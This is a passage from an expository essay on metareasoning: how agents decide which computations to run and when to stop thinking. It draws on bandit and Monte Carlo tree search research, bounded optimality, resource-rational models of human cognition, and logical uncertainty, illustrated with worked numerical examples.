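Many search programs use neither of these rules. They choose simulations with *UCT*, which applies the bandit rule at every position in the tree. It follows the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the program simulates that move more often. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) uses *regret*, the amount an agent loses by not taking the best option, to describe how game search differs from gambling. A gambler wants low total regret over all pulls, while a game program needs low regret only for the move it finally plays.

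John Gittins proved that in a bandit problem with independent levers and steadily discounted winnings, the best policy is to score each lever only on its own record and always pull the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues give an example of a metalevel problem where no such score yields the best policy. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, while the value of option C is known. The agent can learn the value of A or B, and each calculation reduces its total reward by 0.2.

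If C is worth 0, the agent should look at A first. B is the favourite, with an average value of 1, and would still be the favourite if it turned out to be worth 0.25, whereas A might turn out to be worth 1.5. If C is worth 1, the agent should look at B first, because it can choose C if B turns out to be worth only 0.25. The facts about A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each option alone could give both answers.

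Tuisov shows that UCT's scores can be derived from the value of computation with two substitutions. The first replaces each simulation's effect on the program's actual move with its effect on the choice at each position along the way. The second replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value. The resulting scores don't account for how much the moves at the top of the tree differ in value or how likely a discovery deep in the tree is to affect them.

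Tuisov proves that always thinking about whatever the agent is most uncertain about can be arbitrarily bad. In a version of his example, the agent must guess two facts. It has a credence of 0.5 in the first and loses 1 unit if wrong, and a credence of 0.1 in the second and loses 100 units if wrong. Finding out the first fact removes more uncertainty but saves only 0.5 units on average, while finding out the second saves 10. Uncertainty still sets an upper limit on a computation's value, since a computation that reveals very little can't be worth much. For the first check in the bet, Tuisov's formula gives a limit of about 33 units, compared with an actual benefit of 15.

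### Tests with 25 options and with Go

Hay and colleagues compared these policies by simulation on problems with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A computation was one trial of one option. They varied the cost of a trial over a wide range, ran 1,000 problems, and measured the regret of the final choice plus the cost of all trials. The blinkered policy did significantly better than every other policy. The one-step rule stopped improving as the cost per trial fell, because it soon reached a point where no single trial could change its choice. The bandit rule did worse than the blinkered policy even when they gave it a good stopping rule, so it was also choosing the wrong trials.

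The blinkered policy needs prior probabilities for the success rates, and a Go program rarely has them. Hay and colleagues therefore derived an upper limit on the benefit of a trial that requires no prior. If the leading option has an average result of m, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rival has an average of x after n trials, the benefit per further trial of the rival is at most

(2(1 − m)/n) × exp(−1.37 (m − x)² n).

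For example, if the leader averages 0.6, a rival that averages 0.5 after 100 trials has a limit of about 0.002. A rival that averages 0.3 after ten trials has a limit of about 0.023, so it is the better choice for the next trial. In a second test, Hay and colleagues gave every policy the same fixed number of trials, between 200 and 2,000, and averaged the results over 10,000 problems with 25 options each. The bandit rule always did considerably worse than rules based on limits of this kind.

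They then added this rule to Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it on a 9×9 board against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine. The new rule chose simulations only for the immediate move, while UCT still chose them deeper in the tree. The modified program stopped simulating when the estimated benefit fell below a threshold, and it saved unused simulations for later moves. The threshold therefore represented the value of one more simulation later in the game. The ordinary engine could also save simulations, but it used its own stopping rule.

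The modified program played 1,000 games at each of four allowances, 5,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 15,000 simulations per move, and did best at 10,000, where it won 64% of games. Luck cannot explain a margin that large over 1,000 games, although Hay and colleagues chose the threshold by testing several values against the same opponent. The advantage was smaller at 5,000, where stopping early led to bad moves, and at 15,000, where the saved simulations helped little on later moves. The opponent was a strong engine, though not Pachi's best, so the result supports the program's way of choosing simulations but doesn't show that it played top-level Go. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* later used reinforcement learning to find policies that beat UCT at the board game Hex when simulations were few.

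### Planning several moves ahead

Hay and colleagues' Go rule treats the available moves as separate options with fixed values. But a move's value depends on how well the program will choose afterwards, and so on how much it will have worked out by then. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money, and the agent chooses a room and then opens one box in it. The rooms are equally good if the agent has to pick a box blindly, but it should choose the room with five if it can look inside the boxes after entering. For amounts that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a blind pick is worth 50 on average in either room, while the best box is worth 67 on average in the first room and 83 in the second.

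Sezener and Dayan define two values for each move: a *static value*, calculated as if the agent will do no more thinking before its later choices, and a *dynamic value*, calculated as if it will have resolved all its uncertainty by then. Any finite amount of later thinking gives a value between the two. They define the value of a computation as the expected rise in the value of the best move.

For a single choice such as the bet, this definition gives the same 15 units as Russell and Wefald's formula, but for a sequence of choices the results can differ. Suppose the agent is already sure to enter the room with five boxes and can look inside one of them in advance. Russell and Wefald's formula, applied to static values, gives the look a value of zero because it won't change the agent's choice of room. Sezener and Dayan's definition also counts the chance that the look will help the agent pick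 a better box. They prove that, with unlimited computation, an agent that always runs the computation with the highest value under their definition will find the best first move. An agent that uses the older formula with static values may stop too early and miss it.

They tested the static version on artificial trees with 128 possible end points and at most 128 simulations, enough to sample each end point about once. It had the lowest regret when the end points' values were correlated, partly because it was the only method that could exploit the correlation. When the values were uncorrelated, it tied with a Bayesian variant of UCT. In peg solitaire on a 4×4 board, the static version did best with few simulations. With many, the dynamic version matched the best rival method, which is consistent with its assumption that a lot of thinking is still to come.

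All of these programs finish thinking before they make their next move. A robot can also think while it moves. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) describes a robot that must cross a radioactive site. It should keep moving through the most dangerous areas and pause to plan where the radiation is low. A robot that looks only one step ahead cannot foresee that planning will be safer a few metres further on, so it may stop to plan too soon. This error cannot arise in Hay and colleagues' model, where acting ends the process.

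Sezener and Dayan counted simulations rather than running time, and they acknowledge that their values may take a lot of computation. Their method is worthwhile only if each simulation takes long enough to justify the time spent choosing it well.

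## Must an agent also decide how long to decide?

Choosing which computation to run also takes computation. The agent in the bet found its stopping point by working out a table of credences and expected gains. The example so far deducts 2 units for every check and nothing for working out the table. If the table also takes time, the agent seems to need a further decision about whether to work it out. That decision takes time too, so it would need another decision, and so on without end.

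Even a small cost can cause trouble. Suppose the agent has run three clean checks, and working out whether a fourth is worthwhile costs 0.5 units. The fourth check has a value of 0.54 units, so the calculation would use up almost all of the gain. The agent might do better to run the check without calculating anything, but to learn that, it would have to compare the cost of the calculation with its benefit. If this comparison also costs 0.5 units, the agent would have done better to bet straight away.

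Economists met the same regress when they tried to include the cost of thinking in their models. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) surveys the case for modelling people as having limited powers of reasoning. When solving a problem is costly, deciding how best to solve it becomes a second, larger problem. That problem is also costly to solve, so it creates a third, and an economist who wants a usable model has to stop the sequence somewhere.

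Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser studied this sequence formally in 1988. The regress would do little harm if the answers stopped changing after some level, because the agent could then ignore all the levels above it. In 1991 Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, a model can include every level at once. The agent in his model has beliefs about which action to take, how to choose an action, how to choose a way of choosing, and so on, and its choice is optimal given all these beliefs. An economist can use this model to describe the agent consistently, but the agent can't use it as a procedure for deciding, because no agent can work through infinitely many levels.

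Many theorists accept that an agent can be rational without optimising. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin later drew the more radical conclusion that the regress also casts doubt on whether optimising makes an agent rational. For example, an agent might find the exact best answer to a problem that did not deserve the effort.

### How hard is it to choose computations?

The regress would matter little in practice if each level were much easier than the one below it. The bet meets this condition, since a few lines of arithmetic control large blocks of computation. However, Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) that three simple kinds of metareasoning problem are hard in general.

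In one of them, an agent divides a fixed amount of computing time among several problems. The example is a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default route for each city and can compute cheaper ones. With five hours, the company does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it does best to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. Because the sixth hour changes the whole plan, the company cannot find the best schedule by adding one hour at a time.

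Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, even if the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save. That is, the problem is NP-hard, but anyone can quickly check whether a proposed schedule reaches a given saving. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Each city corresponds to an object, with computing time as its weight and the saving as its value. The problem becomes easy if every extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before, because the company can always give the next hour to the city where it saves most. But many algorithms begin with a set-up phase that brings no improvement, just as the agent in the bet had to write its search program first.

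Another hard problem is choosing which options to evaluate before picking one. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all:

| Option | Chance of success | Value if successful | Time to test the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not digging | certain | 1 | none |

A failed dig is worth 0. The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. With 5 units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because finding copper would no longer change its choice. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Even in this small case, the best second test depends on the result of the first, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of options. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that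 choosing the best first test is NP-hard even if every option allows at most one test and has a value of −1, 0 or 1.

In the last problem, the agent must find out which situation it is in. A robot stands at the edge of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it descends or jumps. It can test whether it is inside a building, whether a dropped object hits the ground, and whether it can walk around the gap.

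If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and let the result determine the second test. This plan is worth 5/12, while any plan that starts with another test is worth at most 1/3. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to each test. If the answers can vary at random, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems are much harder than any NP-complete problem.

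These proofs concern the hardest cases, and a method that fails on those may still work well on most problems an agent meets. They also concern agents with a fixed amount of time. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how hard the problems are when the agent can buy as much computation as it likes, as in the bet. They say their results are no argument against metareasoning, but that an agent cannot always compute the policy that decision theory recommends. They also suggest studying "meta-metareasoning", the next step in the regress.

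### Budgeting for metareasoning

One response is to count the time spent on metareasoning as part of the agent's time budget. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) ask how a program should divide its time between working out how to solve a problem and carrying out the solution.

Suppose a program has ten minutes to shorten a delivery route. Its usual method removes 1 km per minute, and each minute it first spends comparing methods raises that rate by 1 km per minute. If it compares nothing, it removes 10 km. If it compares methods for four minutes, it works for the other six at 5 km per minute and removes 30 km. If it compares for nine minutes, it has one minute left and removes 10 km again. The best split is four and a half minutes of comparing, which removes slightly more than 30 km.

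Working out the best split also takes time. If that time is small and constant, the program can subtract it from the ten minutes, which ends the regress after one extra level. That assumption is reasonable if a quick formula gives the split, but less so if finding the split is one of Conitzer and Sandholm's hard problems.

Another response is to do most of the metareasoning before the agent faces any decision. Horvitz, in *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions Under Bounded Resources*, describes this approach in the Protos project, where the designers analyse in advance how much detail different problems deserve and leave the program only calculations it can do quickly.

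A designer could do this for the bet. While the agent's credence in the conjecture is at least 0.5, the expected gain from the next check, worked out earlier, equals 50 × (1 − credence). This exceeds 2 units only if the credence is below 0.96. The designer can therefore give the agent a simple rule to keep checking until it finds a counterexample or its credence passes 0.96.

The agent then needs no table. It updates its credence after each check and compares the result with a stored number. Starting from 0.7, it runs at most four checks, as before. The same rule correctly allows up to five checks for a conjecture that starts at 0.5 and one for a conjecture that starts at 0.95.

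The designer still had to think, and nothing shows that she thought for the right length of time. But she did the analysis only once, and the agent may use the rule thousands of times, so even a long analysis adds little time per decision.

### Judging the program instead of each decision

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that earlier theories set standards that no program can meet. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, which is impossible if finding that action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Good's type II standard does not count the time spent finding the best sequence of computations.

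They propose *bounded optimality* as a standard instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. In their notation, the best program is

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs that it can run, and E is the set of environments that the agent might face, with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in those environments.

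This definition avoids the regress because V includes the effect of everything the program does. If a program spends a second deciding what to think about, it acts a second later, and any loss from the delay lowers V. A program that reasons about its own reasoning is the best candidate only if its better decisions make up for the time this takes.

A best program also has to exist, at least on a machine with limited memory. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. It can hold a vast but finite number of different programs, so at least one must have the highest expected score under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian don't identify which one.

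They could find the best program for much simpler agents, which choose from a list of ready-made procedures. Each procedure has a known running time and a known quality, meaning the expected utility of the action it recommends. If there is a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each unit of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the utility lost while it runs. They point out that utility cannot really fall at a fixed rate forever, because it has a finite range, but the assumption is a useful approximation for short delays.

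An agent that doesn't know its deadline may do better to run several procedures in turn. Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time in 30% of cases, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.25, and no other program made from these three does better.

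Russell and Subramanian tested this idea on a simulated machine that sorts mail by reading postcodes. The machine must finish one letter before the next arrives, and can choose from 40 neural networks with different running times. They assumed slower networks read more accurately. At the best operating speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage was larger when the letters arrived less regularly, because the machine more often needed a quick answer to fall back on.

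They also describe a program for a designer who doesn't know what deadlines to expect. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadlines. But if there is no deadline and delay makes an answer less valuable, the program cannot tell when to stop unless someone tells it how good the answer must be. This is a form of Simon's satisficing in which the standard comes from an analysis of what the best program would achieve.

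Bounded optimality gives a designer a goal, but not a method for finding the program that meets it. Russell and Subramanian expect the strict version to be hard to achieve for more complex agents, and nobody knows the best chess program for their 8-megabyte machine. Searching for a good program also takes computation, so the designer faces the regress again, though it no longer makes the standard impossible to meet.

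Judging whole programs also means that the best program for a machine can waste checks on some conjectures. Suppose a machine is too simple to track its credences and can only store a maximum number of checks. Of every ten conjectures it bets on, nine have a starting credence of 0.7 and one has 0.95. The best maximum is four, but for a conjecture that starts at 0.95, the expected value is then 91.9 units, while stopping after one check would have given 95.5.

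Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, discusses this kind of case together with the regress. He calls it rational irrationality, since the agent seems to act irrationally because it deliberated rationally. One response is that the wasteful checks are rational because a rational method led to them. Thorstad prefers to judge the method and the action separately, so the machine can have the best available method and still sometimes do the wrong thing.

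### Learning to choose computations

A program can learn a good metalevel policy from experience, so a designer doesn't have to find one by analysis. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this, *Bayesian metalevel policy search*. It relies on two quantities that are easier to calculate than the full value of a computation. One is the *one-step value*, the expected improvement in the agent's choice if it acts immediately after the computation. The other is the value of perfect information.

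If the agent runs the computation and then continues in the best way, the expected improvement is at least the one-step value, because the agent could have stopped after one step. It is at most the value of perfect information, because no amount of computing can do better than knowing the truth. In the bet, the one-step value of the first check is 15 and the value of perfect information is 30. The optimal plan improves the agent's choice by 28.1, before subtracting the cost of the checks.

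Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of a computation as

w₁ × one-step value + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant facts − w₄ × cost.

The third term is for problems with many unknown facts, where one computation may concern only a few of them. The bet has only one unknown fact, so its second and third terms are equal. The first three weights add up to 1, so the estimated improvement always lies within the limits. The weight on cost is at least 1, because a computation may be useful only if the agent runs others after it, which add to the cost.

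The program learns the weights by trying different values on many simulated problems, using an optimisation method to choose which to try next from the results so far. It looks for the weights that earn the most, which aren't always those that give the most accurate estimate. For example, with w₁ = 0.125, w₂ = 0.875 and w₄ = 3.36, the formula gives exactly the right value for the first check in the bet, 21.4, but the agent would stop after three clean checks, one too early. Setting w₁ and w₄ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the one-step rule, which undervalues the first check but always stops at the right time.

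In the first test, the agent had to predict one of two outcomes after collecting up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which reduced its reward. A correct prediction was worth 1 and a wrong one −1. The learned policy was never more than 5.19% below the optimal policy, and the gap was largest when the deduction per piece was smallest. On average, the learned policy did 20.3% better than the one-step rule, counting only deductions at which the optimal policy collected more than one piece of evidence. When the deduction was large, the one-step value alone predicted the true value of computation almost perfectly. The value of perfect information mattered more when the deduction was small, because the agent could then benefit from long sequences of computations.

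The second test used Hay and colleagues' problem of choosing among options with unknown success rates, with two to five options and at most 25 steps. In the third, the agent had to plan a route through a branching tree in which every place held a hidden reward of 1 or −1, and it could pay to uncover any of them. These are the average scores after subtracting the cost of computing, per move in the case of planning:

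| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | not computed for large trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned by Callaway and colleagues | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| As much computing as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned policy achieved 99.1% of the optimal score in choosing an option. For planning, Callaway and colleagues could find the optimal policy only for the two smallest tree sizes, where the learned policy achieved 98.4% of the optimal score. For larger trees, finding the optimal policy would have taken more than six hours, so nobody knows how close the learned policy came. They also trained a general-purpose neural network to choose among the options. It scored 0.58, less than the one-step rule, although it received more than five times as much training as the learned policy.

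These scores leave out the time spent choosing computations, so a fourth test included it. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20. She can run weather simulations on one computer, each for a single city. The learned policy took between 1 and 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation, while Callaway and colleagues assumed that each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. To be cautious, they allowed 3.6 seconds for each choice, and she could still run at most one fewer simulation as a result. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

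The tornado is an easy case for metareasoning because each simulation takes so long. Callaway and colleagues found that the method remained useful when a computation took much longer than choosing it. They did not count the time spent on training, which makes sense only if the manager will use the policy many times. The method also requires an exact model of how the agent's own computations work, and the time needed to exactly calculate the value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts.

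### Do people think for the right length of time?

People also have to choose what to think about, because they have limited time and a brain of fixed size. When the chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions per second. According to Callaway and colleagues, Kasparov examined about three per second and still played almost as well.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses the Rubik's cube as an example. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, but they need to memorise only a few dozen to a few hundred standard sequences. The human method is worse if we count only moves, but excellent if we also count memory and calculation.

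The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into *resource-rational analysis*, where a strategy is *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited time and computing capacity. The researcher first describes the problem that a mental ability solves and its ideal solution. She then proposes a set of strategies that the mind might be able to use, and works out which one gives the best results after a deduction for the time and computation it uses. Finally, she compares that strategy's predictions with what people do. If they don't match, she revises her assumptions about the problem or the mind and repeats the process.

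Lieder and Griffiths applied this method to *anchoring*, the tendency to give estimates that are too close to a starting number. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Suppose people start from the number they have just seen and adjust it in small steps, each of which takes time and improves the estimate less than the last. A resource-rational person would stop before the effect of the starting number had disappeared, although psychologists usually treat the remaining bias as an error.

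This explanation predicts that people will adjust more when errors cost more and less when time costs more. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman reported two experiments that tested this. They controlled what participants knew about the quantity they were estimating, varied the costs of time and error separately, and let participants spend as long as they liked on each estimate. Participants adjusted as predicted, whether they had chosen the starting number themselves or the experimenters had provided it.

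In a 2022 study of planning by Callaway, Lieder, Griffiths and others, participants chose a route through a network of locations, each with a hidden gain or loss. Before setting off, they could click on a location to uncover it, for a fee. The experimenters could see from the clicks what each participant considered, in what order, and when they stopped, and could compare this with the optimal policy for the same network.

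In some networks but not others, the optimal policy resembled a familiar rule of thumb, such as always exploring the most promising route next. People changed how they planned to suit the network, and their clicks fitted the optimal policy better than any single rule of thumb. But they departed systematically from the optimal policy, and the researchers suggested that people may have further mental limits that the model left out. The experiment replaced thoughts with clicks, which have a known price, so it shows that people can sensibly ration computations they are charged for, but not how much of a burden an ordinary thought is to them.

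Other studies apply the same approach to different abilities. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe models of how people choose between mental strategies, how much effort they put into controlling attention, and when they give up trying to remember something. They also mention a language model trained with a reward for useful reasoning minus a penalty for its length.

### Can the right cost make any behaviour look rational?

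Critics object that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable costs after seeing the data. The bet shows that this objection is serious. Suppose a person bets "true" after two clean checks, and we don't know how costly she finds a check. Stopping there is optimal if each check costs her between 4.84 and 8.82 units. Stopping after six clean checks would be optimal if each cost her between 0.33 and 0.66. Every stopping point fits some cost, so we can't tell from one decision whether she is rational.

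The usual reply is that the cost must also explain her other decisions. Suppose we raise the value of a correct bet from 100 to 400 units and change nothing else. If a check costs her between 4.84 and 8.82 units, she should bet after four clean checks, or five if her cost is near the bottom of that range. If she still stops after two, the explanation was wrong. Researchers can also set the costs themselves, as in the experiments on anchoring and planning. Some behaviour, such as running more checks after finding a counterexample, doesn't fit any positive cost.

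This reply is a better defence of particular models than of the whole approach. A researcher whose prediction fails may still add another mental limit and try again, which is the last step of resource-rational analysis. Her new model is convincing only if it correctly predicts behaviour that she didn't use to build it. The anchoring model passed a test of this kind, because the researchers derived the effects of time and error costs before they measured them. The suggestion from the planning experiment that people have further mental limits still needs such a test.

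### A good habit for an open conjecture

An agent with an unbounded goal can use the same approach to stopping. The table shows how well the agent in the bet would do if it followed a habit of running at most a certain number of checks and stopping early if it found a counterexample:

| Maximum number of checks | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 91.4 |
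| 5 | 90.9 |
| 8 | 87.5 |
| 10 | 84.8 |

A habit of three or five checks is almost as good as the best plan. Even an agent that runs up to ten checks does much better than one that bets immediately. If doing the exact calculation reduced its payoff by more than half a unit, the agent would do better to skip the calculation and follow any of the three best habits.

To prove that four is the best maximum number of checks, we needed to know how much each check lowers the agent's payoff and how likely it is to find a counterexample. Nobody knows this likelihood for a real open conjecture, since it depends on where the smallest counterexample lies, if there is one. The agent could try to estimate it, but that would take more computation, whose value it couldn't calculate exactly either. It can still have a habit that works well across many conjectures, and bounded optimality measures this kind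 of success.

The agent could learn such a habit without finding out whether its bets were right, as Callaway and colleagues' program can. When that program stops during training, its reward is the expected utility of its choice according to its own beliefs. This works only if those beliefs are accurate on average, which an agent can most easily test on conjectures that mathematicians have already settled.

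Settled conjectures may mislead an agent that learns from them, because people are more likely to have discovered that a conjecture is false if the counterexample was easy to find. The agent would expect its checks to find counterexamples more often than they do, so it would become confident too quickly and stop too soon. In the bet, suppose a check finds a counterexample to a false conjecture only a quarter of the time, but the agent assumes half. It will run at most four checks when it should run up to six, and its expected payoff will be 83.3 units instead of 84.3.

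## How can thinking about a fixed mathematical fact be worth anything?

The agent in the bet has a credence of 0.7 in the conjecture, and each clean check raises it. Standard probability theory rules out both this starting credence and the increases. In that theory, an agent spreads its credence over the possible states of the world, and a mathematical truth holds in all of them. The agent's credence must therefore be 1 from the start if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, so the agent already knows which bet wins. No check could change its choice, so every check has a value of computation of −2.

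Philosophers call this assumption *logical omniscience*, and no real agent satisfies it. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, give the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. Most people would say the probability is 0.5, although arithmetic already determines the answer and we lack only the computing power to find it.

### Credences that change by thought alone

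The usual argument for logical omniscience is about betting. Suppose the conjecture is true, and the agent sells a ticket that pays 100 units if it is true. With a credence of 0.7, the agent expects to pay out 70, so it is glad to sell for 71. But it will lose 29 units in every possible state of the world. Credences are *coherent* if no set of bets that the agent considers fair would guarantee it a loss. So a coherent agent must be certain of every mathematical truth.

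The philosopher Ian Hacking answered this argument in 1967. Until someone proves the conjecture, neither the agent nor the buyer can tell that the ticket is a sure win. Hacking proposed that an agent should consider every state of the world that it does not yet know to be impossible, including some that a better mathematician could rule out. The agent keeps considering states in which the conjecture is false until it finds a proof. On this view a credence of 0.7 is coherent, and a computation works like an observation because it rules out possibilities.

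I. J. Good had a similar idea of probabilities that change through thought alone, which he called *evolving* and later *dynamic*. A chess player, for example, may study a position and raise her credence that White is winning from 0.6 to 0.9. Her credences need to respect only the logical relationships she has found so far. Thinking can be worth something to her because her credence can change.

The same problem arises in science. The philosopher Daniel Garber's 1983 paper *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* discusses a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised. Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not fully explain. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity implied the drift, which rightly made him more confident in the theory. But an agent that is already certain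 of some evidence learns nothing by taking it into account again. Garber concluded that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that his theory implied the drift. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory.

Garber also found it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as irrational but excuse ignorance of the world. An agent that doesn't know the smallest prime above one million is no less rational than one that doesn't know how many books the Library of Congress holds.

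Garber considered two ways for an agent to learn that a theory h implies some evidence e. The agent could set its credence in e, given h, to 1 and adjust its other credences until they are consistent again. But there are many ways to adjust them, some of which raise its credence in h while others lower it. Garber preferred to treat "h implies e" as a statement like any other, in which the agent may have a credence between 0 and 1. When the agent learns that the statement is true, it updates by *conditioning*, the standard rule, which sets its new credence in any claim to its old credence in that claim given what it has learned.

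Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that this approach has serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence. Metareasoning needs less from the approach than Garber did, because an agent only has to be able to hold intermediate credences in logical claims and revise them sensibly as it computes.

In logic a false mathematical statement implies everything, but an agent should not count the consequences of a contradiction it has not found. Bloom and Demski imagine someone betting on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd or even. One of the two answers is false, so it implies that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If she counted that implication and her credence in the false answer were 0.5, the bet would seem to be worth at least 500 million dollars to her. But to derive the billion dollars, she would have to show that the answer is false, and then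 her credence in it would be 0. Until then she should value each answer by the terms of the bet.

### A theorem prover that has not finished

Horvitz and Klein's *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (1995) shows how a theorem prover can calculate credences of this kind from its own progress. A theorem prover is a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Theirs uses propositional logic, which combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not".

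Their prover uses the *matrix method*, which assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion false, and looks for a situation that fits. Suppose the premises are "it isn't raining or the road is wet" and "it is raining", and the conclusion is "the road is wet". The prover lists the premises and the denial of the conclusion as clauses:

- not raining, or wet
- raining
- not wet

A *path* takes one statement from each clause. One of the two paths here contains both "raining" and "not raining", and the other contains both "wet" and "not wet". A path with a contradiction is *closed*. Since both paths are closed, no situation fits all three clauses, and the conclusion follows. Without the premise that it is raining, the path "not raining, not wet" would be *open*, meaning it has no contradiction, and would describe a counterexample, a dry day with a dry road.

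With n clauses of m statements each, there are mⁿ paths. When two statements near the start of a path contradict each other, every path that begins the same way is closed, so the prover can discard them all at once. For 20 clauses of three statements there are about 3.5 billion paths, and a contradiction at the fifth clause closes about 14 million of them.

The prover can therefore track the share of paths it has ruled out. Many other methods derive new statements from the premises until they find a contradiction, and it is hard to tell from their progress how close they are to finishing.

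Let p be the prover's initial credence that the conclusion follows. Let q(s) be the probability that, if the conclusion does not follow, the prover searches a share s of the paths without finding an open one. If the conclusion does follow, there are no open paths, so the search is certain to be clean. By Bayes' rule, the prover's credence after a clean search of a share s is

p / (p + q(s) × (1 − p)).

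One way to find q(s) is to assume that the open paths are scattered at random. With three open paths, the chance that all of them lie outside the first 40% is about 0.6³, or 0.22. Paths that share most of their statements tend to be open or closed together, so Horvitz and Klein suggest applying this reasoning to groups of similar paths. In their experiments, they measured q(s) directly.

They generated 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses of three statements drawn from four basic statements and their denials. Of these problems, 30% had no open path, so p was 0.3. When there was an open path, the prover had not found it after 40% of the search in one case out of five, so q(0.4) was 0.2. Finding no open path in the first 40% of the search therefore raises the credence that there is none from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68.

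They then added a rule of thumb that reorders the statements within each clause before the search. On the same problems, q(0.4) fell to 0.08, so the same share of clean search raised the credence to 0.84. The search became stronger evidence because by that point it would more often have exposed a false conclusion.

These problems are so small that a program could settle any of them by trying all 16 combinations of true and false for the four statements. The measured curves also apply only to problems generated in the same way. The experiment therefore shows how to turn partial progress into a credence, but it doesn't test the method on theorems that are hard to prove.

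### Prove more, or act now?

Horvitz and Klein next consider an agent that must choose between two actions, such as fighting and fleeing, when the better one depends on whether the prover's conclusion follows. The agent should fight if its credence is above the threshold at which the two actions have equal expected utility. This threshold is

p* = L / (L + G)

where L is how much worse fighting is than fleeing if the conclusion does not follow, and G is how much better it is if the conclusion does follow.

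Suppose fighting is worth 100 if the conclusion follows and 0 if it doesn't, while fleeing is worth 60 either way. Then L is 60, G is 40 and the threshold is 0.6. With an initial credence of 0.3, the agent should flee if it has to act at once. If it has time to search 40% of the paths first, it will flee if it finds an open path and fight if it doesn't, since its credence will then be 0.68. Using the measured curves, the search has these effects:

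| | Without reordering | With reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the search is clean | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Credence after a clean search | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Expected payoff of searching 40%, then acting | 63.6 | 68.6 |
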